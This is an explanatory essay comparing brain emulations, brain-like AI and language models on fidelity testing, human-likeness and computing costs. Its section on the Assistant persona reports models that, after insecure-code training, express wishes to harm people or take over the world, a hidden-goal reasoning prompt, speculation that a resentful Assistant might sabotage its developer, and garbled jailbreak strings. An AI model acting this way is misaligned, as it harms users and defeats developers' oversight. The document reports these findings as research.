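The 0.5% figure is invented, but the reasoning applies to anything that changes slowly in human societies. Customs that have lasted for centuries among humans might last only months among fast emulations, even if the emulations had exactly our nature. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his scenario covers.

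Other weaknesses are easier to fix. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) admires Hanson's use of social science but finds some of his extrapolations strained. For example, Hanson supports a claim about the advantages of large emulation cities with a magazine article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum also suspects that Hanson's enthusiasm for prediction markets comes from his hopes for society today. A bigger problem now is Hanson's assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Conventional systems are already far past halfway, and nobody has emulated a mouse, so his forecasts about the demand for emulated workers look much weaker than those about how copies of people would treat one another.

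### Many copies acting as one

In a 2010 paper, Shulman considers the narrower case in which copies of one person are willing to give up their lives for their group, which he calls a superorganism. Its operators would raise output by saving a member at its most alert, starting a fresh copy for each short task and deleting that copy afterwards. They could also test the saved version's loyalties exhaustively and then run each copy too briefly for it to develop different values.

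Shulman thinks some people alive today might agree to this. A few might not regard deletion as death if a nearly identical copy carried on. Others might regard it as death but care more about a cause, as soldiers do. He also describes how the attitude could spread. If a woman makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, even if she cares only about her own future selves. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group of such copies with even a modest advantage could then outbid copies that wanted to stay alive.

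His example from war shows how differently such a group might behave from the person it came from. Suppose one power can destroy another in a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, each of whom would have a 90% chance of dying. A superorganism could replace its losses by building new hardware, and might regard them as no worse than the deletions of a normal working day. A society of copies might therefore start such a war even if each copy kept the original's character, because the copies it lost could be replaced. Knowing the original as a neighbour or colleague would not have suggested this.

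In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson is sceptical about the scale. He says that in nature and in business, small groups often share values closely but large ones seldom do, because the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions. Copies in different jobs would learn different things, and what they learned may be hard to merge into one mind. A single master copy that was best on average could be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before they existed, including that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for them.

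Shulman partly anticipated the problem of learning, since he allows operators to save a new version of a copy after it has learned a job. But the new version is a slightly different person, and the operators would have to test its loyalties again. The reset method therefore works best in jobs that require little learning, such as treaty inspection, one of Shulman's examples. Teams of inspectors would regularly return to their saved states, so that they could search another country's territory without taking its secrets home.

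### Right for seconds, wrong after months

We have assumed so far that the copy is accurate. A real one would probably contain guesses, because no scan is likely to capture everything that matters, and builders would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning.

*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion between the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about an ambitious uploading plan. It gives a standard argument for leaving most of the brain's chemistry out of a model. People can react so quickly that chemicals only have time to diffuse across the tiny gaps at synapses, so everything else involved in fast thinking must be electrical and happen at the cell membranes. Davidad accepts this, but warns that membranes contain dozens of kinds of protein that affect how a neuron responds, and that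 a scan of the brain's shape alone might not reveal them.

A reader objected that most of what we care about takes people more than five minutes and requires thinking, which may depend on slower changes in the synapses. A model without those changes might perform well-practised tasks but fail at anything new. Davidad himself has reportedly said that the first uploads might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories.

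Builders would notice that failure within minutes, but they might not notice if a model formed memories by a slightly wrong rule. Thiergart suggested that AI could fill the gaps between sparse samples of tissue, and that builders could check whether the result was statistically indistinguishable from recorded brain activity. She also acknowledged that the recordings might have missed something important. Most recordings last minutes or hours, so a learning rule fitted to them would be untested over the years of experience it would have to govern.

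An example with invented numbers shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose a psychologist scores irritability out of 100, and the original's score normally varies by about 5 points from day to day. The filled-in learning rule makes the copy 0.1 points more irritable each day than the original would have become. After a day, the difference is too small to notice. After 100 days it is 10 points, twice the normal variation, and the copy's friends have started to avoid it. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would go through those 100 days in less than two and a half hours.

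If the daily errors were random instead, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical difference after 100 days would be only about 1 point. The dangerous errors are those that always push in the same direction, the kind a wrong learning rule would produce.

The discussion distinguishes human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave similarly but work differently inside. Copying the structure of a real brain is a reason to expect a human-like system. That reason weakens a little each time builders fill a gap in the copied structure by training for the right output, as the fly networks trained to detect motion showed.

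### Testing a copy against its original

Linssen and Koene propose measuring an emulation's fidelity with a large battery of tests that compare it with the real person. Some measure activity in the simulated network, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others are ordinary psychological tests. In an N-back test, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the person has to adapt when the feedback changes without warning. Linssen and Koene would also test professional skills and specific personal memories.

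An emulation is meant to match the original person, so a high score on a test of ability can be a sign that the copy is inaccurate. For example, a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Memory tests would be especially useful if the original had written down some private events before the scan and kept the record from the builders. A system that had only learned to imitate the person would probably invent an answer about them, like the diary-trained model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

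Linssen and Koene suggest running the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, before the shock of a new existence has had time to change the person. That is the best time to find faults in the copying, but any slow divergence would be smallest then. Detecting slow divergence would require repeating the tests over months of the copy's experience, and by then there would be nothing to compare the results with. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the original would be dead. Even a surviving original would have spent those months living a different life, and people change anyway.

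Comparing copies avoids part of this problem. Linssen and Koene recommend checking a model against alternative versions, such as ones with smaller time steps. Builders could test their guesses the same way, by filling the gaps in one scan in several ways and running the resulting versions in the same simulated surroundings. If two versions diverged more than repeated runs of a single version do, the guesses would affect how the emulation behaves, and at least one guess would be wrong.

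With the irritability numbers, if only one version had the fault, it would take about 20,000 one-day runs of each to detect the difference. With 100-day runs, a handful would probably be enough. Long tests therefore need much less total computing time than short ones to find this kind of fault.

| Test | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity of the simulated network** | Errors in the simulation, such as neurons that fire in step because the time steps are too long | Wrong memories or motives in a network whose activity looks normal |
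| **Psychological tests just after the upload** | Damage to attention, working memory or planning | Slow changes |
| **Private memories withheld from the builders** | Invented or missing memories | Changes in temperament or values |
| **The same tests over many months** | Changes in the copy | Whether the original would have changed in the same way |
| **Versions with different guesses, run side by side** | Behaviour that depends on the guesses | Mistakes that all the versions share |

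Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that running an emulated person for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage the model, and that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders unknown in nature. A worried operator could restore the copy to its saved state every evening so that it never lived past the period the tests had covered, but it would then remember nothing from one day to the next, much like the amnesic patient H.M.

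## Are language models, which learn from human text, closer to human minds than brain-like AI?

People say "um" more often before rare words than before common ones, because they start a sentence before they have finished planning it and rare words take longer to find. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) points out that engineers could train a chatbot to say "um" in the same places. But the chatbot would be reproducing a pattern in human speech and would have no trouble finding the word.

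Today's language models resemble people mostly because they were trained to imitate human output, and they often seem far more human than their design would suggest. A chatbot would hesitate because it learned from text in which people hesitate, whereas an accurate emulation of a speaker would have the mechanism that makes the speaker hesitate.

### How a system can copy people without copying brains

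In the first stage of its training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. It gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the word that the writer really used more likely. If the model gave that word a probability of *p*, its penalty is

−log *p*

This is zero when the model predicts correctly with complete confidence, and it grows as *p* shrinks. The rule doesn't refer to brains, but what people write depends on what they know, want and feel, so a model can't predict their writing well without learning a good deal about their minds.

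A brain-like AI could work more like a human brain than a chatbot does and still behave less like a person, because a language model is trained to continue text as people do, while a brain-like AI might only learn facts about what people write. If a condolence letter contains the words "I'm so sorry for your", pre-training pushes a language model to continue with "loss", as the writer did. The brain-like shopkeeper that cared only about its bank balance could read the same letter and learn that people write this after a death. If it sold flowers, it might then use the phrase with customers.

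The contrast isn't absolute. Developers also train language models with rewards, and they could train a brain-like AI to imitate people.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to copy human output. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict the choices. In many of these experiments, people repeatedly choose between slot machines or similar options and have to learn the payouts by trying them.

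The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on their choices was 0.44, which corresponds to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. The average penalty was 0.58 (about 56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (about 57%) for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

Centaur also did well on some experiments unlike those in its training data. In one, people chose between three slot machines, and no experiment in the training data had exactly three. Centaur gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 66%. The specialised model gave them 38%, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing.

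These predictions are impressive, but predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses the left machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 45 times. The rule "they'll repeat their last choice" would be wrong only once in 99 predictions. But a program that played the game by repeating its own last choice, starting on the left, would choose left forever.

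Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. They had it play a game in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped after 50 turns. People usually switch machines within several turns of the swap. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting people's choices in this game but adapted in a more human way when it played. Centaur also made many more errors than people do in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it hadn't trained on.

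Binz and colleagues had also tested this kind of independent play, with better results. In one slot-machine game, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, with a similar amount of deliberate exploration. Namazova and colleagues used the same type of game but looked at how choices changed with the number of turns left. People explore more when they have more turns to use what they find. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern, so it can evidently score about as well as people while playing differently.

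In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed everything from the transcripts except the choices, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of four tasks. When they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", Centaur beat the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the answers. That's partly right, but the second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcripts still showed people pressing other keys. A good predictor should therefore have ignored the order, even though a good simulated participant should have obeyed it.

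Centaur's clearest failures involve human limits that it lacks. ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes a news report in which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers describes tests where Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Nautilus gives an opposite example, in which Centaur missed a difference obvious to any reader and rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" as morally equivalent to doing it "to shave him".

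*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of human thought and might have been able to model data from almost anything. If researchers had trained it on data from imaginary creatures whose memories grew clearer with time, it might have predicted their behaviour just as well. The training data explain most of Centaur's likeness to humans, as they did for the worm connectome that walked like a fly.

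Centaur may still help psychologists choose which experiments to run on humans. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) examines theories built from simulated data. AI agents designed experiments, and Centaur simulated 25 participants for each. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten human experiments, and they report that such theories can generalise to people.

### What a match with brain activity shows

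Researchers also compare the internal signals of language models with human brain activity. Usually, volunteers hear or read a text in an fMRI scanner, and a language model processes the same text. The researchers use part of the data to fit a weighted sum of the model's internal signals that predicts the activity at each point in the brain. They then measure how well the predictions correlate with brain activity during passages they didn't use for fitting.

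Centaur does slightly better than Llama on tests like this, although it was never trained on brain data. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a game. Centaur's signals predicted the scans better than Llama's did. For people reading short sentences, the improvement in correlation was real but tiny, at about 0.007.

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six versions of each of three language models, each specialised in one of the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life or abstract ideas. For half the tests they specialised the models with extra training, and for the other half they only added an instruction to the model's input. They then checked whether, for example, the social version was the best at predicting activity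 in brain regions associated with thinking about other people.

Each specialist model tended to rank highly in its matching brain region. The team tested 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, using three sets of scans from 62 people in total. The matching specialists ranked above chance in all 18, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Specialising models in irrelevant ways, such as training them on pirate English, did not produce a comparable effect.

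The versions made with instructions are especially informative because an instruction doesn't change a model's weights. A few words of instruction made the same model match a different part of the brain better. The test must therefore depend heavily on which information a model represents, and it provides little evidence about whether the model processes that information as a brain does. When a story turns to a quarrel, both the listener's brain and the language model have to keep track of who is angry with whom. This is a real similarity, but it doesn't imply that the model has anything like the circuits that make people angry.

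### The assistant as a character

Most people meet a language model as an assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that these assistants seem so human because a model learns in pre-training to simulate the many characters in its data, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Developers then train it further on conversations, which selects and refines one character, "the Assistant". On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

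On this account, it's a mistake to treat the whole model as a person, but reasonable to ask what the character wants or believes. Psychology can help even though the model isn't a copy of a brain, because the model has learned how people with particular traits tend to behave.

Some of the best evidence comes from training that had unexpected side effects. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This would be hard to predict by thinking only about code, but if a person secretly put security holes in your program, you would probably think worse of their character in general. When the researchers instead had the user ask for insecure code, so that writing it was no sign of malice, the wider bad behaviour did not appear.

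Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Researchers found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern increased this kind of misbehaviour, and suppressing the pattern reduced it. This is better support than the behaviour alone, which Marks and colleagues mostly explained after the fact.

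The Assistant doesn't have to resemble an ordinary person. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer and tie, as if it had a body. In another test, researchers started Claude's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and it continued with a plan to make paperclips. The model probably drew on fiction, since paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

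This account also suggests how a language model could seek revenge without a human drive to retaliate. Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant believed people had mistreated it, the model might portray the Assistant as resentful and even have it sabotage its developer.

### Where language models stop resembling people

Getting better at predicting human language can make a language model's predictions less like a human reader's. People take longer to read words they don't expect, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with reading times. Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that better predictors used to match human readers better, but that studies since about 2022 have found the reverse.

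The main reason seems to be memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore much better than most readers at predicting the word "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in". It can also recall a word from thousands of words earlier in a text.

Sentences that strain human memory show the difference. Many readers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and their reading slows at the main verb, "ate". Language models predict less slowing there than readers show. When researchers weakened a model's access to common words earlier in the sentence, its predictions came closer to human reading times. Models trained on less text also match readers better. A brain-like AI with a human-sized working memory might get lost in such sentences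 even if it had never read about confused readers.

Language models also make some mistakes that are strange by human standards. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one version of Claude worked out that it did, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Researchers have found meaningless strings of text that make models comply with requests they would normally refuse, an effect psychologists would not expect a few garbled words to have on a person.

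Marks and colleagues attribute errors to the author rather than the character. If a novelist wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C, the scientists in the novel will believe it too. This is a sensible explanation of many errors, but it makes their theory harder to test, because they can count human-like behaviour as evidence for the character and usually attribute bizarre behaviour to the author.

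They also report a result that is harder to explain this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would do a task it liked, and tails meant a harmful one. Asked to continue the user's message rather than reply to it, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such tests, the model before conversational training usually chose the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote in the user's message.

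Marks and colleagues don't know how fully the Assistant character explains the model. At one extreme, the model could be a neutral simulator, and all the goals would belong to its characters. At the other, it could have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. They think much more reward-based training could make the human analogy less reliable, but their impression is that this had not happened during 2025.

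### Knowing things and finding them out

Byrnes sees a different gap between language models and people. He thinks the models are superb at applying knowledge people already have, and regards them as a kind of low-fidelity emulation of that knowledge. But he doesn't think they reproduce the way a brain works out something new. He expects that ability to come from the cortex's learning algorithm, which is why he thinks copying the algorithm matters so much.

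In 2026, AI systems proved results that no mathematician had proved before, so they could not have copied the proofs from human text. That rules out the simplest version of this view, in which AI trained on human text can only recombine what people have found.

A narrower version of Byrnes's view still holds. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, so an AI system can learn from many attempts without a person judging each one. Few other subjects allow this. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem also gains new habits and intuitions, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. The proofs show that discovery doesn't require a brain's methods, but not whether AI makes discoveries the way people do.

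The ability can be real despite this difference. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a language model's strategy as incompetent because it isn't the human one. A prediction of the models' mathematical ability in 2026 based on how little they resemble a cortex would have been far too low.

### What each kind of likeness can predict

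Copying the brain's mechanisms is most useful for predicting an AI's behaviour in new situations that depend on those mechanisms, while copying human text is most useful where people have written a lot about similar situations. The brain-like AI in the table learns the way the cortex does but has only the drives its builders chose to add.

| What someone wants to predict | Brain-like AI | Language model |
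|---|---|---|
| **Tone, manners and stated moral opinions** | Poor guide without knowing its rewards and upbringing | Often a good guide, since human text is full of examples |
| **Mistakes caused by limited memory** | Good guide if the builders copied the limits | Poor guide, though the model can imitate such mistakes |
| **The effects of further training** | Human learning may suggest how fast it learns and what it forgets | It helps to ask what the trained behaviour would imply about a person's character |
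| **Conduct in a situation nobody has described** | Depends mainly on its drives | Uncertain; it may borrow from the nearest story |
| **Ability to make discoveries** | Human discovery is relevant if the learning method is accurate | Test results are a better guide than likeness to people |

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a system will become careless after 30 hours of work without a break. An emulation that included the chemistry of sleep would probably make more mistakes, whether or not anyone told it the time. A brain-like AI would do so only if its builders had copied whatever makes brains tire. A language model might write like an exhausted person if its instructions mentioned the 30 hours, because many people have written about being exhausted. Otherwise, the operator would have no reason to expect human tiredness and would learn more by checking the model's work.

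## What abilities could be expected of a brain-derived system?

An emulated accountant would do mental arithmetic about as slowly as the original. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to multiply 47 by 86. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that even a fairly simple model of a human brain takes about a billion billion calculations a second, so the hardware would perform 20 billion billion while she worked out the answer, 4,042. Those calculations would all go into updating her neurons, and she would have no more access to them than a living person has to the chemistry of her synapses.

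An emulated accountant could use a calculator program, work faster than a living accountant, or work alongside a hundred copies of herself. Those abilities would come from the computer, while her way of learning and the amount she could keep in mind would come from the brain she was copied from.

### What comes from the brain

The most valuable ability a system could inherit from the brain is probably learning from little experience. A child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. Byrnes (2023) notes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer then uses in a year of work. For AI, the analyst Holden Karnofsky estimated that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use.

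Carl Shulman has suggested that people stop learning too early. On this view, a brain of our size could keep learning usefully for millions of years, but our ancestors died of other causes long before that. If he's right, a brain-derived system that never aged might become far more skilled than any human expert. Byrnes is sceptical, partly because people's skills tend to level off well within a lifetime.

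People also learn while they work, which today's language models normally don't do. A manager who corrects a new employee doesn't usually have to repeat the correction every day. A brain-derived system would share this strength only if its builders had copied the brain's plasticity.

An emulation would have the original brain's limits as well as its strengths. An emulation of someone who can repeat only seven digits could repeat only seven, however fast it ran. It would also need reminders. Byrnes imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking whether it reminds him of anything. Bob sees no connection until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then the connection is obvious. Evidently his brain doesn't search all his memories each time he looks at something. An emulated Bob would need the same hint, even with all his memories stored in a computer.

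Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds boredom, fatigue and errors of judgement to the list. People guessing how much a company will grow in five years, for example, tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. An emulation would do the same. If it ran faster, it would have more time to check its first answer, but it would still have to think of checking.

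Builders of a brain-like AI could choose which features of the brain to copy. They might copy the cortex's way of learning but give the system a larger working memory and connect it directly to a calculator. Nobody knows whether they could remove human limits without losing some human strengths.

### What comes from the computer

Speed is the simplest advantage of running on a computer. Sotala points out that a mind that thinks only 10% faster than its rivals gains the equivalent of more than a month of extra thinking time on them every year.

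Faster processors would speed up an emulation directly, but adding more processors helps only with work that they can do side by side. Amdahl's law gives the effect. If a share *f* of the work can be divided among *n* processors, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 95% of a program can be divided among processors, running it on 1,000 of them makes it only about 20 times faster. A brain emulation should divide well, because neurons all work at the same time, but the processors would have to keep exchanging spikes. Sotala suggests that a mind could use extra processors to consider more things at once instead of thinking faster. An unaltered emulation couldn't do this, because it would have no extra neurons to run on them.

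A person usually needs two or three decades of growing up and training before doing skilled work. Once one emulation has the skill, it can be copied without repeating the training, and each copy needs only the hardware to run it.

Passing on a single skill is harder than copying a whole mind. Sotala expects digital minds to share skills to the extent that they can separate those skills into modules. In a brain, knowledge of surgery is probably spread over synapses that also store other things. A hospital could copy an emulation of its best surgeon a thousand times, but an emulated lawyer might still have to go to medical school to learn surgery. Sharing might be easier for brain-like AI. Engineers already train conventional networks on many machines at once by pooling the changes to their weights, and some brain-like learning methods might allow the same.

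Saved states let operators restart a worker from a point when it was rested, as Shulman proposed, and they also make research on people much easier. A school could teach fractions by different methods to two copies of a pupil, both started from the same saved state, so that differences between pupils wouldn't affect the result. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, jefftk expects such experiments to bring rapid progress in education, motivation and productivity.

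A brain-derived system could be copied and run in large numbers, which would be an advantage over living people but not over conventional AI systems, since companies already do this with them. If a brain-derived system outperformed a conventional one, the reason would probably be something it inherited from the brain, such as its way of learning.

### A hundred copies at a hundred times human speed

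Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a chemist, each at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year they do

100 copies × 100 years each = 10,000 person-years of thinking

If the job is to assess 10,000 unrelated molecules, the copies can use all 10,000 years. But if each step depends on the one before, they have only 100 years, because extra copies can't start a step until the previous one is done. The copies also share one person's training and blind spots, so they would probably produce fewer new ideas in their 10,000 years than 10,000 different chemists would in one year.

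Laboratory experiments would run no faster. A reaction that takes a month would seem to the chemists to last more than eight years, and they could do only 12 such experiments one after another that year. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the chemists' speed in place of the number of processors. If 90% of a project is thinking and 10% is waiting for the laboratory, thinking 100 times faster would make the whole project about 9 times faster, and thinking 1,000 times faster would still make it less than 10 times faster.

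Salamon makes a much larger claim about speed. She notes that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and reached emulation first, she argues, those four years could become 4,000 years to design safety measures. This requires emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed for the whole four years. At 100 times human speed, they would have 400 years, or 200 if building them used up half of the lead. Running more copies would not lengthen any of these periods.

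The value of the extra time depends on the work. Emulations could spend it on mathematical theory, but AI safety research also involves training systems and observing their behavior. A three-month training run would last 250 years for researchers running at 1,000 times human speed, and a four-year lead has room for only 16 such runs in sequence. Salamon considers it an advantage that computers would seem slower to emulations, because the slowness would help them keep track of the AI programs they were testing. That is reasonable, but it also means that emulations would spend much of the 4,000 years waiting for results.

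Few emulations, if any, would last the whole four thousand years. If Hanson is right that they would have to retire after a few subjective centuries, the project would need a long succession of researchers, each learning what the previous ones had found. The four thousand years are best understood as an upper limit that only purely theoretical work could approach.

### How much computing an emulation needs

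Emulations could reach such speeds only if computers were powerful enough, and the power needed depends on how much of the brain's detail they have to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), depending on the level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases in 2025. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point, as the fly model does. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five parts and includes brief changes in synapse strength. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the detailed case at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

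The table compares these figures with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The comparison assumes that only arithmetic takes time.

| What the model calculates | FLOP/s needed for human speed | Time El Capitan would need for one second of a brain's activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Average activity of groups of neurons** | 10¹⁵ | Less than a thousandth of a second |
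| **Spikes of single neurons** | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 seconds |
| **Five parts per neuron (the 2025 detailed case)** | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8 seconds |
| **Electrical activity in thousands of parts per neuron** | 10²² | An hour and a half |
| **Chemical concentrations as well** | 10²⁵ | Two months |
| **The states and locations of proteins as well** | 10³⁰ | 18,000 years |

Most participants in the 2007 workshop guessed that emulation would require a level of detail somewhere between single-neuron spikes and chemical concentrations. If modeling spikes is enough, running one emulation at 1,000 times human speed would take nearly 600 supercomputers like El Capitan. If chemical concentrations must be modeled too, it would take millions of them to run one emulation even at human speed.

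Neither of the 2025 cases includes long-term plasticity, so these emulations could not form new memories. This matters a great deal for the argument from speed, because a mind that soon forgets its earlier conclusions can't make use of a century of thinking. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that an emulation that can't learn might still be useful and fairly easy to make. Presumably it could do short tasks, such as checking one clause of a contract, and a company could run many copies at once. This would increase the total person-years of work without letting any copy think about one problem for longer.

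Arithmetic may be a smaller obstacle than memory and the links between chips, which now limit large simulations more, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Processors' peak speed has tripled every two years, or grown 243-fold over a decade, while the speed of the links has grown only 1.4 times every two years, or about fivefold over a decade.

A typical simulation updates every neuron and synapse at intervals of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At 1,000 times human speed, the computer has 100 nanoseconds for each update. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so chips at opposite ends of a large data centre could not exchange signals between updates. Engineers could ease the problem by having the chips exchange spikes less often, since spikes also take time to travel through a real brain. The simulation could also update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues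 say could reduce the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude.

The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain* reports that an early human-scale simulation, run by Dharmendra Modha in 2012, was 1,500 times slower than a brain. It simulated more than 500 billion neurons on 1.5 million processors. Modha estimated that matching the brain's speed would have taken 12 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

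*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the state of every synapse has to fit in their memory. The estimate allows for plasticity, memory and more efficient methods. According to the post's summary, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or roughly $175 million to $700 million a year.

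At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead becomes 20 years. In a year, the hundred chemists do 500 person-years of thinking instead of 10,000. Running them takes about two million chips, or 5% of the world's expected stock at the end of 2026.

The post's estimates are rough, were made with help from the AI model Claude, and apply to early emulations on chips designed for other AI. Specialised hardware might be much faster. Sotala also notes that if the software for digital minds takes longer to develop than the hardware, plenty of computing power could be available when they arrive. Speeds of 1,000 times human may therefore be possible eventually, but Salamon's argument depends on reaching them at the start, while a rival is only four years behind.

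### Simulating a chip one transistor at a time

Much of this computing demand comes from copying the brain's parts instead of working out what they do. Byrnes compares two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the second is vastly slower.

Old video games show how large the difference can be. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly in software struggled to run its games at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. Less exact programs had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, usually with a few fixes for particular games. Another program simulates every transistor of very old games, and in 2011 even the fastest computer available could not use it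 to run *Pong*, a simple tennis game from 1972, at normal speed.

In this comparison, an emulation is like the transistor simulation and a brain-like AI is like the program that just multiplies. To estimate how much computing a brain-like AI would need, Byrnes starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith for the funder Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith asked how much computing it would take to match what the brain can *do*, which might be far less than it takes to copy how the brain works. Byrnes estimates that at most about 10¹⁴ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and counts one operation per spike, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks the true figure is probably much lower, because engineers who understood the brain's methods could rewrite them to suit a chip.

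One high-end gaming graphics card can perform almost 10¹⁴ operations a second. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers know how to build one and have spent a few years making it efficient. The 2025 detailed case for emulation needs about 140,000 times as many operations a second as that graphics card can perform.

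There are good reasons to doubt that a single PC would be enough. A commenter on the post objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers, whereas only a small fraction of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Byrnes also raised his estimate of how much information a brain stores from at most 10 gigabytes to at most 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the card's own memory. Memory is also why Jacob Cannell thinks that training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards.

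Even if Cannell is right, brain-like AI would need perhaps a tenth or less of the chips that the 2026 post estimates for one emulation. A company that wanted human-level work would therefore have a strong reason to choose brain-like AI over emulations, because it could run more copies for the same money and each would probably be faster.

Programmers could write efficient emulators of the Super Nintendo because they knew what its chips were for, but no one yet understands the cortex that well. Small errors also matter more for some purposes than others. A player hardly notices if a game's colours are slightly wrong, but a slight error in how synapses store memories could ruin a copy of a particular person. Recreating that person may therefore require detail that a company interested only in the copy's work could leave out.

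### Does the brain's design set a ceiling?

Eth claims that the brain's architecture limits what an emulation can do, and that AI designed from scratch has no such limit. He accepts that adjustments might make an emulation cleverer than any living person, but presumes, with little argument, that other AI could go further.

In one sense, a brain-derived system's abilities have no limit, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computer program by hand. But even a fast emulation would be slow at this. Suppose an emulated chess player runs at 1,000 times human speed and follows a chess program on paper, spending a minute of her own time on each position. She gets through about 17 positions per second of real time, while a good chess program on a laptop examines millions.

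The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that a computer can play chess better than any human while using less computation than an insect's brain. He thinks it's possible that a mind no smarter than a crow could outdo human scientists if it were designed for science. People have had very little time to evolve since science began, so it would be surprising if their brains were ideal for it.

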